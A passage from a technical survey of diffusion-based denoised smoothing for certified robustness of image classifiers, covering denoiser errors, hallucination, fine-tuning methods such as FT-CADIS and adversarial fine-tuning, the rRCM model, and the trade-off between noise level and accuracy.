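The noise level can also be estimated without a clean image. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) offers an explanation of why some denoisers work well without being given σ. If images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, most components contain almost nothing but noise, and the noise level can be estimated from them. With 3,072 values of pure noise, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.3%. If this estimate clearly differed from the intended σ, that would suggest a bug or input images that were already noisy.

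### Images unlike the training data

A denoiser learns from its training images how much each component varies. If new images vary more, it removes too much. At σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained on images whose fine texture has $s$ = 0.1 removes 96% of that texture. For a medical scan or a fabric in which the same component has $s$ = 0.5, it should remove 50%, and λ is 0.52. If new images are smoother than the training images, the denoiser removes too little. When $s$ is 1.0 in the training images and 0.1 in the new ones, it leaves 80% of the noise instead of 4%.

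A defender who has clean examples of the new kind of image can measure λ on them and compare it with the value for images like those in the training set. Without clean examples, the defender can use the norm of the noise estimate as a rough check. At a fixed σ, images with more texture than those the denoiser was trained on should produce larger estimates. An unusually large norm could also mean that the noise level is wrong, so this check works only after the defender has confirmed the timestep.

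### Errors that build up over many steps

One-shot denoising gives the diffusion model a real image with fresh Gaussian noise, the kind of input it was trained on. In a multi-step method, only the first step gets this kind of input. Every later step starts from the model's own output, which already contains an error. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. According to *SOAR* (2026), an early mistake changes the images on which the model makes its later predictions, so small errors can add up and the mismatch grows with the number of steps.

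Ning and colleagues compared the network's noise predictions on freshly noised CIFAR-10 images with its predictions during 20-step generation, using 50,000 samples at each timestep. The predicted noise always had a larger norm during generation. They attribute this to the error in each prediction of the clean image, which adds variance to the input of the next step.

Yu and colleagues attribute the larger norm to a falling ratio of picture to noise. After each step, the picture is slightly fainter and the noise slightly stronger than the next timestep implies. The network's prediction is larger when its input is noisier, as in their fixed-timestep test.

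Yu and Zhan started from real images with added noise, as a multi-step defence does. Coarse structure lost energy throughout denoising, while fine detail lost energy mainly near the end, when the model restores it. The model therefore overestimates the noise in this setting. A defender can detect this by adding noise to clean images at several timesteps and comparing the norm of the model's noise predictions with the norm at the same timesteps during multi-step denoising.

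Part of the error is in the size of the noise prediction. Ning and colleagues made generated images more realistic, without retraining, by dividing every prediction by a constant. They stress that this corrects the prediction's size but not its direction.

Exposure bias also depends on the sampler. Ning and colleagues found less of it with the Heun solver, which corrects each step with a second evaluation of the network, than with the Euler solver. Carlini and colleagues got better accuracy than one-shot denoising with EDM, a deterministic sampler that normally uses the Heun solver. Exposure bias therefore doesn't rule out multi-step methods. A one-shot image has no accumulated error, but at high noise levels it loses so much detail that a sampler with small accumulated errors can produce a more recognisable picture.

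### The attacker's perturbation

An attacker changes the image before the defender adds noise, so the denoiser receives $x + a + n$, where $a$ is the perturbation. In the worked example, the denoiser removes the same share $k$ of all three. At σ = 0.5, it removes 96% of a perturbation in fine texture and 20% of one in coarse structure. Removing $a$ counts as overestimation because $a$ is not part of the added noise, but this error helps the defender. An attacker who knows the denoiser can limit the removal by putting the perturbation where the denoiser removes least.

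The noise estimate is no use for detecting such an attack, though the certificate does not depend on detection. On a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, the added noise has a norm of about 13.9, which varies by about 0.18 from one draw to the next. A perturbation of norm 0.5 changes that norm by only about 0.01. Averaging many noisy copies does not help either, because it cancels the added noise but leaves the perturbation in the image, and the defender has no clean version for comparison.

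### Hallucination

At high noise levels, a noisy image could have come from clean images of several classes. The denoised image can then show plausible content of a different class from the original, which researchers call hallucination. In this case the denoiser makes both kinds of error, removing content of the original class as if it were noise and leaving in noise that happens to resemble another class.

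Suppose a component is +1 in every image of class A and −1 in every image of class B, and the classes are equally common. The ideal one-shot estimate of the component is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, which has the same sign as the noisy value $y$. For an image of class A, the estimate therefore has the wrong sign whenever the noise is below −1. This happens in 0.003% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 2.3% at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 1.0. These percentages are only illustrative, because real classes differ in many components, but hallucination rises steeply with σ for the same reason.

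The example also shows why one-shot and multi-step denoising fail differently. At σ = 1.0, a noise value of −1.5 turns an image of class A into $y$ = −0.5. One-shot denoising returns −0.46, a faint version of class B. A random multi-step process that works perfectly returns a full-strength image of class B 73% of the time and one of class A the other 27%. Carlini and colleagues likewise saw blurred images from one-shot denoising and realistic images with invented details from multi-step denoising.

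Detecting hallucination requires judging what an image shows, and *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* uses the classifier for this. It counts a denoised image as hallucinated if the classifier mislabels it. This test takes little enough computation to repeat at every training step, but it also flags images that still show the right object and merely differ from those the classifier was trained on. The paper acknowledges that ordinary classifiers often make this mistake at first, so it repeats the selection as the classifier improves.

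Whether an image counts as hallucinated also depends heavily on the classifier. For one-shot CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, the share counted as hallucinated would be 15 points higher with Carlini and colleagues' Wide-ResNet than with their ViT. A more careful test runs several classifiers of different designs on each denoised image. Hallucination is likely if they all predict the same wrong class, but if their predictions differ, the image is probably just hard to recognise.

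### How far denoised images lie from the originals

Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the total effect of these errors on 3,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They added noise at various levels, denoised each image in one shot, and measured its ℓ2 and LPIPS distances from the original. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a trained network.

Both distances grew clearly with σ, but the denoised images were still much closer to the originals in ℓ2 distance than the noisy images were, and their perceptual distance rose far more slowly. The ℓ2 result is expected in theory, because an ideal denoiser always reduces the average squared error. In the worked example, the squared error falls from $\sigma^2$ to $s^2\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$.

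The distance can grow even as the denoiser gets a smaller share of the noise wrong, although Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute the growth to greater misestimation at higher noise levels. For coarse structure with $s$ = 1.0, the ideal denoiser leaves 94% of the noise at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 50% at σ = 1.0. The typical error in the image still rises, from 0.24 to 0.45 to 0.71, because it equals the misestimation multiplied by σ. For the same reason, poor predictions at very low noise levels do almost no harm.

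Covariate shift occurs when the classifier receives images unlike the ones it was trained on. A denoised image's distance from its original measures this shift only indirectly. An ideal random sampler would cause no covariate shift, because its images would, as a group, look exactly like real photographs. But their average squared distance from the originals would be twice that of the one-shot images, which do cause covariate shift because, as a group, they are too smooth.

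Comparing classifiers gives more direct evidence of the shift. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ViT scored 97.9% and the Wide-ResNet 95.2%, a gap of 2.7 points. The gap was 15 points on one-shot images, but only 0.2 points on images from the EDM sampler at the same noise level. Since EDM adds no information about the original, the Wide-ResNet's extra errors on one-shot images came mainly from their unfamiliar look.

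### From image errors to the certified radius

These errors affect the radius only through $p_A$, the winning class's share of the vote. Suppose a classifier adds up one coarse component with $s$ = 1.0 and 99 fine ones with $s$ = 0.1, and outputs "elephant" if the total is above 0.5. In one elephant photograph, the coarse component is 1 and the fine ones are zero. The table shows the result with noise at σ = 0.5.

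| Setup | Average total | Standard deviation | Share for "elephant" | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 1.0 | 5.0 | 54% | 0.05 |
| Ideal denoiser | 0.8 | 0.44 | 75% | 0.34 |
| Ideal denoiser, threshold lowered to 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 82% | 0.45 |

The denoiser makes the radius nearly seven times as large because it removes almost all the noise from the 99 fine components. It also removes a fifth of the coarse component, which brings the average closer to a threshold set for clean images. Lowering the threshold to match recovers part of the loss. Fine-tuning a classifier on denoised images works on the same principle.

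A large pixel error can leave the class unchanged. Hedayatnia and colleagues put one-shot denoising in front of ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0 on 500 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 62.0% | 38.6% |

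Quadrupling the noise hardly affected accuracy on the digits but halved it on the photographs. This is probably because a few thick strokes identify a digit, and these survive denoising, while telling a cat from a dog in a tiny photograph often depends on finer detail.

The damage is also uneven within a dataset. At σ = 0.5, the ViT of Carlini and colleagues correctly labelled 71.6% of CIFAR-10 images denoised in one step. If the errors were spread evenly, every photograph would have a radius of about 0.29. But 32.1% of the photographs had a certified radius of at least 1.0, which requires about 98% of votes to be correct, so the errors must fall mostly on the others. If the denoiser removes the same decisive detail from nearly every noisy copy of a photograph, the votes can even agree on the wrong class.

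## Adapting the classifier to the denoiser's errors

A defender who has the classifier's weights can keep the denoiser fixed and train the classifier on its outputs. This gives up part of the original appeal of denoised smoothing, which did not require training the classifier. The guarantee still holds if the defender recomputes the certificates with the retrained classifier.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

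The simplest remedy is to continue the classifier's training on denoised photographs. For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, the defender adds fresh noise, denoises the result in one shot, and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{FT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log F_y\big(D(x+\delta)\big)\big],$$

where $F_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the true class. This resembles the stability loss, but the classifier learns instead of the denoiser, and the true label replaces the classifier's own.

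Hedayatnia and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to explain why this should help the smoothed classifier. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the average loss over many noise draws is at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction. Reducing $L_{\text{FT}}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. The argument is only approximate, since certification counts votes rather than averaging probabilities.

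Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT this way on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy rose too, from 77.0% to 81.5% at σ = 0.5.

Weaker classifiers seem to gain more from fine-tuning. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-110, and its certified accuracy rose from 61.4% to 69.6% at radius 0.25 and from 23.0% to 42.8% at radius 1.0. A larger gain is plausible because convolutional networks trained only on CIFAR-10 handle blurred one-shot images worse than the ViT does. But the 20-point gain at radius 1.0 is surprising, and so is a final accuracy seven points above the ViT's.

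Fine-tuning can correct for changes that the denoiser makes to most images, such as blurring, but it cannot restore content that the denoiser has removed or help with a denoised image that now shows a different class.

### FT-CADIS: leaving out hallucinated images

If the denoiser turns a noisy picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, ordinary fine-tuning still trains the classifier to label it a cat. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* argues that training on such images harms the classifier, and proposes a method, FT-CADIS, to exclude them.

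1. Make $M$ noisy copies and denoise each one. $M$ is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
2. Classify the denoised images. Keep those that the classifier labels correctly, and treat the others as hallucinated.
3. If none is correct, keep the one with the highest score for the true class. Without this rule, training starts slowly, because the classifier has seen few denoised images and rejects too many.
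4. Train on the kept images with the usual cross-entropy loss.
5. If all $M$ images were correct, also search near them for harder images and train on the hardest.

In symbols, let $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_M$ be the denoised images and $K$ the set of those kept. The loss in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\hat{x}_i \in K} -\log F_y(\hat{x}_i).$$

The loss in step 5 applies only when every image was correct:

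$$L_{\text{MAdv}} = \max_i \; \max_{\|z-\hat{x}_i\|_2 \le \rho} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(z),\, \bar{F}\big).$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the classifier's average prediction over the $M$ denoised images, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The search for $z$, the image whose prediction differs most from the average, starts at a denoised image and stays within a distance ρ of it, usually 0.25. This search needs only the classifier's gradient, because the denoiser has already run. The total loss is $L_{\text{SCE}} + \lambda L_{\text{MAdv}}$, with λ between 1 and 4.

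The table compares the results for the same ViT and denoiser on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training of the ViT | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on denoised images | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3% | 68.4% | 54.5% | 39.9% |

With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about half a point, so chance does not explain the gains at the three larger radii. At radius 1.0, FT-CADIS matches the 39.8% certified by DRT, an ensemble trained on noisy images. At radius 1.5, it certifies 23.5%, compared with 30.4% for DRT.

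On ImageNet, FT-CADIS certified 71.9% of images at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0 and 39.4% at 2.0. Carlini and colleagues' system reached 71.1%, 54.3% and 29.5% with a classifier more than three times as large. This comparison does not show how much the fine-tuning helped, because the smaller classifier was also trained on a different collection of two billion captioned images, and the comparison includes no ordinarily fine-tuned classifier.

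#### What each part contributes

An experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0 separates the two ideas behind FT-CADIS.

| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.633 | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| All images kept, with the search for harder ones | 0.726 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Full FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
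| Search applied to every photograph | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Most of the improvement at large radii comes from the search for harder images. Leaving out the misclassified images adds 1.3 points at radius 1.0 but subtracts 4.3 at radius 0. Sun and colleagues had raised ACR in a similar way, by deliberately discarding images on which their network did badly under noise. FT-CADIS also drops some images that are merely difficult.

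In the last row, the search also runs on photographs whose denoised copies the classifier sometimes misclassifies. This makes the classifier very robust but useless. Its certified accuracy is near 10% at every radius, and its ACR is almost exactly the 0.38 expected of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Raising λ further, from 0.5 to 8 at σ = 0.5, increased certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5% but lowered it at radius 0 from 75.7% to 68.6%. A low λ is therefore better for a defender who cares mainly about small perturbations.

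#### Training only a small part of the classifier

On ImageNet, FT-CADIS uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, the adapted layer uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. The defender trains these thin matrices and the final classification layer, which together have 0.9 million parameters, instead of training 87 million.

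Training took 8.4 GPU-days with LoRA and 11.2 without it, and ACR at σ = 0.5 was nearly the same (1.001 with LoRA, 1.013 without). For a company that doesn't want to maintain two full classifiers, the saving in storage matters more than the saving in training time, because the company can keep its ordinary model and load the small LoRA correction only for robust predictions.

### Searching for noise that misleads the classifier

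Random noise seldom produces the denoised images that mislead a classifier most. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for them during training. Their objective is

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\varepsilon}\, -\log F_{\phi,y}\big(\hat{x}(\varepsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where φ stands for the classifier's weights and $\hat{x}(\varepsilon)$ is the one-shot image obtained after adding the noise ε. Taken literally, the inner search has no limit, because sufficiently large "noise" could turn any photograph into any other. The algorithm searches only near a random draw.

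1. Draw standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_0$ and find the timestep that matches σ.
2. Add the noise to the training image, denoise the result in one shot, and compute the classifier's loss for the true label.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each noise value. This requires a gradient through both the classifier and the denoiser.
4. Move every noise value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
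5. If any value has moved more than $r_{\text{adv}}$ from its start, bring it back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been $M$ updates in all. ($M$ here counts updates, whereas in FT-CADIS it counts noisy copies.)
7. Add the final noise to the original image, denoise it, and train the classifier on the result with the true label.

The step size η controls how severe the training images are. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, and warn that larger steps can change what the picture shows. More updates have a similar effect and take longer. They used one update for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and set no limit $r_{\text{adv}}$ because an unrestricted search had worked best on MNIST. Even without that limit, a value can move by at most $M\eta$.

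#### What the search changes

Changing the noise by Δ has the same effect as changing the photograph by σΔ, because the denoiser receives only their sum:

$$x + \sigma(\varepsilon+\Delta) = (x+\sigma\Delta) + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The method is therefore ordinary adversarial training of the whole pipeline, with one noise draw at a time. At σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, a step of 0.1 changes each pixel value by 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels. The total change to a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 2.8, well beyond the radii the paper reports for this dataset.

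Random sampling during certification would almost never produce such noise. The step shifts the noise by about 5.5 standard deviations along one direction, and a random draw would land that far along a direction fixed in advance less than once in ten million tries. Training on these cases can help the certificate only indirectly, by moving the classifier's decision boundary farther from ordinary denoised images.

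Unlike FT-CADIS, this method does not check whether the denoised images still show the right class before making them harder to classify. Even so, training did not collapse, perhaps because one small step changes the images less. Hedayatnia and colleagues do not test whether the check would improve their results.

### Results of the adversarial training

Hedayatnia and colleagues compared three versions of each classifier, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the best certified accuracy across noise levels.

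| Training | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on denoised images | 61.4% | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Adversarial fine-tuning equals or beats ordinary fine-tuning throughout the table, but at a fixed noise level it sometimes does worse at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 from 79.0% to 76.4% and raised it at radius 0.75 from 43.0% to 47.2%.

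#### Small test sets

The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of about five points. The gain from 59% to 64% at radius 1.0 is five more certified images. Even if both classifiers were tested on the same images and no image lost its certification, all five changes would be gains by chance one time in 32. The gains at other radii add less evidence than they seem to, because the same images count at several radii.

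The CIFAR-10 results come from 500 test images and have a standard error of about two points. The gain of 3.8 points at radius 1.0 is therefore suggestive but could be due to chance. The gain of 5.8 points at radius 0.5 is stronger evidence.

Results on MNIST give an idea of how much two training runs can differ. Hedayatnia and colleagues tried one update with a step of 0.1, once without a limit and once with $r_{\text{adv}}$ = 0.1. If the limit applies to each value separately, as the word "clamp" in their algorithm suggests, these settings are identical, because a single step never exceeds 0.1. Yet certified accuracy differed by up to 2.2 points at σ = 0.25. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning that they highlight for MNIST is also 2.2 points, from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25. Their largest MNIST gain is 3.2 points, at σ = 1.0 and radius 1.75.

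#### Average radii that are too large

The paper's ACR values cannot follow its own definition, which counts misclassified images as zero. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above about 1.6. The untrained ImageNet system classified 73% of images correctly at that noise level, so its ACR can be at most 0.73 × 1.6, or about 1.17, but the paper reports 1.250.

The paper's ACR figures are consistent with averaging over correctly classified images only. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the area under the untrained system's certified accuracy curve is about 0.41, which is its ACR under the usual definition. Dividing this by the system's accuracy of 78.4% at radius 0 gives 0.52, close to the 0.524 that the paper reports.

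This changes the comparison between methods, because misclassifying hard images no longer lowers a classifier's ACR. At the same noise level, the reported ACR rises from 0.621 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.658 with adversarial fine-tuning. Under the usual definition, the values are about 0.49 and 0.50. The mistake does not affect the certified accuracies.

#### The pixel scale and the strong baseline

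Hedayatnia and colleagues do not state which pixel scale their radii use. Their formula matches the diffusion timestep to σ without doubling σ, whereas FT-CADIS doubles the usual noise level. Leaving σ undoubled is correct only if it is already on the model's −1-to-1 scale. If the radii in the table were also on that scale, a reader would have to halve them to get the usual units, and the 46.6% at radius 1.0 would become a result for radius 0.5.

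Other evidence favours the 0-to-1 scale. In the DiffSmooth experiments, one-shot denoising with an ordinary ResNet-110 certified 62.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 25.0% at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 61.4% and 23.0% for the same combination. The results would no longer agree closely if Hedayatnia and colleagues' radii were halved. Anyone who wants to rely on those radii can check the scale in the code the paper links to.

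The scale does not explain why their fine-tuned ResNet-110 does so well. At σ = 1.0, ordinary fine-tuning gave it a certified accuracy of 37.6% at radius 1.0. The same kind of fine-tuning in the FT-CADIS experiments gave the much stronger ViT only 28.1%, even with ten times as many noisy copies. With 500 and 1,000 test images, a gap of more than nine points is very unlikely to be chance. Different training settings could be responsible, but until someone repeats the experiment, comparisons within the paper are more useful than its absolute numbers.

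A convincing test would fine-tune Carlini and colleagues' ViT both ways, with several random seeds, and certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The present evidence is not enough to support Hedayatnia and colleagues' claim of a new state of the art, but adversarial fine-tuning may well improve certified accuracy at moderate and large radii.

### One model for denoising and classification

All the methods so far run a large diffusion model on every noisy copy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) removes this step. Its model, rRCM, learns to give noisy and clean versions of a photograph similar representations (the lists of numbers from which its last layer predicts a class). The defender still adds noise, as in other randomized smoothing, but rRCM classifies each noisy copy directly, without a separate denoiser.

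Training starts without labels. Lei and colleagues add the same noise pattern ε to an image at two neighbouring strengths, giving $x + t_1\varepsilon$ and $x + t_2\varepsilon$. The model should give this pair similar representations and keep them apart from those of other photographs. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the representations of the pair from image $i$, scaled to length one, the loss for that image is

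$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.2.$$

The sum runs over all images in the training batch. The loss is small when $u_i$ is much closer to its partner than to the representations of other images. Pairs at many noise strengths form a chain from almost pure noise to the clean photograph. When Lei and colleagues matched noisy images directly to clean ones instead, certified accuracy fell as the gap between them grew.

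A second loss of the same kind compares two altered versions of a clean photograph, for example with different crops and colours. Without it, the model tends to learn trivial representations. The defender then fine-tunes the model on labelled noisy images at one σ, with extra loss terms that reward confident predictions and agreement between two noisy copies of the same image.

#### Accuracy and cost of rRCM

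Lei and colleagues timed certification on one A800 GPU and tested 500 ImageNet images. The first two rows use 10,000 noisy copies per image, and the third uses 100,000.

| System | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising with a ViT | 232 seconds | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 6 seconds | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
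| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 101 seconds | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

The smaller rRCM is nearly 40 times as fast as one-shot denoising with a classifier of the same size, and is more accurate at every radius in the table. Certifying 10,000 images would take 17 hours instead of 27 days.

Whether rRCM is more accurate depends on which system it is compared with. Carlini and colleagues' published system, which has a larger classifier, certified more images than either rRCM model at radii 0.5 and 1.0. FT-CADIS certified more than both methods at every radius in the table (71.9%, 60.1%, 45.8% and 39.4%), but its classifier had learned from far more images than rRCM, which Lei and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, rRCM certified 73.4% of images at radius 0.25 and 39.2% at 1.0, compared with 80.3% and 39.9% for FT-CADIS.

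rRCM also needs much more training than a fine-tuned classifier. Lei and colleagues pretrained it for 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, about 1,900 passes through ImageNet, and then trained it for another 150 passes for each noise level. FT-CADIS started from an existing classifier and needed five passes for each noise level.

A defender could save some of that work by using one fine-tuned model at several noise levels, but this may reduce accuracy. Lei and colleagues trained and certified the larger ImageNet model at σ = 0.25, and it scored 77.4% at radius 0. A model trained at σ = 1.0 scored 67.8% at radius 0 when certified at σ = 0.25.

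### Choosing a remedy

All of these methods change the classifier's weights, so a customer who can only send images to a commercial service cannot use them and has to improve the denoiser instead.

For a defender with the classifier's weights and a few GPU-days, ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images is the best place to start. It needs no gradient through the denoiser, and it improved certified accuracy for every classifier in these experiments except the one for MNIST at σ = 1.0, where denoising already worked well. Fine-tuning with LoRA keeps the original classifier available for everyday use. If that classifier is weak, replacing it may help more than fine-tuning it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' ViT had higher certified accuracy without fine-tuning than Hedayatnia and colleagues' ResNet-110 had with it.

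FT-CADIS is worth the extra work when large radii matter more than clean accuracy, and its CIFAR-10 gains were measured on the full test set. A defender with enough GPU memory to compute gradients through the diffusion model can also try Hedayatnia and colleagues' search, with one update and a small step. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data should be the baseline, and detecting a gain of three or four points takes thousands of test images.

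rRCM is the better choice for a system that has to classify or certify many images, despite the training it requires. At the speeds Lei and colleagues report, a prediction from 100 noisy copies would take about 2.3 seconds with one-shot denoising and 0.06 seconds with the smaller rRCM.

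## Choosing the noise level: certified accuracy against clean accuracy

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹($p_A$), so for a fixed $p_A$ it grows in proportion to the noise level σ. But more noise also hides more of the image, so the winning class usually gets a smaller share of the vote. The table shows both effects for one image.

| σ | Winning share $p_A$ | Φ⁻¹($p_A$) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
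| 0.25 | 99% | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Doubling σ increases the radius only if Φ⁻¹($p_A$) falls by less than half. The radius therefore increases when σ goes from 0.25 to 0.5, because $p_A$ stays above the required 88%, but it does not increase when σ goes from 0.5 to 1.0, because $p_A$ does not stay above the required 74%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* computed the best σ for the CIFAR-10 test images, using the pretrained system of Carlini and colleagues, and found that it varied substantially from image to image.

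The average certified radius (ACR) over a test set also peaks at a moderate σ. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed them at the same noise level. The ACR rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.0. It fell because the classifiers got fewer images right; the average radius among correctly classified images rose throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80.

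### Accuracy at each noise level

The table breaks down the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues by noise level. Their classifier has an unsmoothed accuracy of 88.6%.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

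At radius 0, smoothing costs 5.8 points at σ = 0.25, 11.5 at σ = 0.5 and 28.6 at σ = 1.0.

Most papers publish only the best figure in each column, but no single classifier achieves all of them. The σ = 0.25 version certifies nothing at radius 1.0. The σ = 1.0 version covers radius 3.0 but certifies 50.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, call it misleading to compare such a combined curve with that of a single smoothed classifier. The combined curve still helps to choose σ when the required radius is known, but the defender should then read the whole row for that σ.

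### Where the lost accuracy goes

Accuracy falls because the noise destroys information, the denoiser makes errors that the classifier handles badly, and the voting rule rejects some images.

The effect of the vote is the easiest to measure. Accuracy on single noisy copies equals the average share of votes for the right class, so it can be compared with accuracy after voting. The table compares the two for the CIFAR-10 ViT of Carlini and colleagues, which is 97.9% accurate without smoothing.

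| σ | Single denoised copies | After the vote, certified at radius 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 71.6% | 77.0% |
| 1.0 | 50.8% | 49.5% |

At the two lower noise levels, voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because the right class still wins on many images even when some noisy copies are misclassified. At σ = 1.0, voting no longer helps because the right class often gets less than half the vote and CERTIFY abstains.

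In some of those abstentions, the class with the most votes is correct. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* re-ran one-shot denoising on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1.0, the correct class received the most votes on 69.6% of images but could be certified at radius 0 on only 62.0%. The gap grew to 20 points at σ = 2.0. A defender who needs a prediction but not a certificate therefore loses less accuracy than the certified figures indicate.

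Separating the effect of lost information from that of denoiser errors is harder, because nobody knows the best accuracy possible on noisy photographs. But if any system reaches a given accuracy at some σ, the noisy images still contain enough information to reach it. At σ = 1.0, the EDM sampler raised the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' Wide-ResNet by 18 points, so a better denoiser or further training could recover at least that much of its loss. Recovering the accuracy lost because noise destroyed information requires a lower σ.

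### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. The table shows the classes on which the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of Mohapatra and colleagues are least and most accurate.

| σ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

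The gap doubled from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. In one example at σ = 1.0, the classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to shrinking decision regions. Suppose the base classifier labels values between −1 and 1 on a line "cat" and all other values "dog". At the centre of the cat region, 95% of noisy copies stay inside it when σ is 0.5, and 68% when σ is 1.0. Near the edges, more copies fall outside, so the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" on a slightly narrower stretch. At σ = 1.4, that stretch runs from about −0.47 to 0.47. When σ exceeds about 1.48, fewer than half the noisy copies stay inside even at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never outputs "cat".

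In many dimensions, a bounded region disappears at a much lower noise level. If the cat region were a ball of radius 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it would disappear at a σ of about 0.018, because the noise has a typical length of 55σ. Real decision regions are not balls, and a denoiser brings many noisy copies back into the right region. But a class surrounded by others can still lose more of its region than a class whose region extends far in some directions.

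Training on noise doesn't always solve the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues constructed a two-class dataset, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in which a noise-trained classifier can get nearly all of one class wrong at σ of about 0.7. They also smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained without noise, at σ = 0.5. It gave almost every noisy image the same label, so its smoothed accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes.

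They did not test denoised smoothing, so the size of the effect is unknown. Denoisers could reduce it by restoring most images, or increase it by making uncertain images look like whatever was common in their training data. The defender can measure the effect by calculating accuracy separately for each class, which needs no extra votes.

### Combining noise levels in a cascade

Jeong and Shin combine several smoothed classifiers, each with its own σ, in a method they call cascaded smoothing. All of the smoothed classifiers can use the same diffusion model and the same ordinary classifier.

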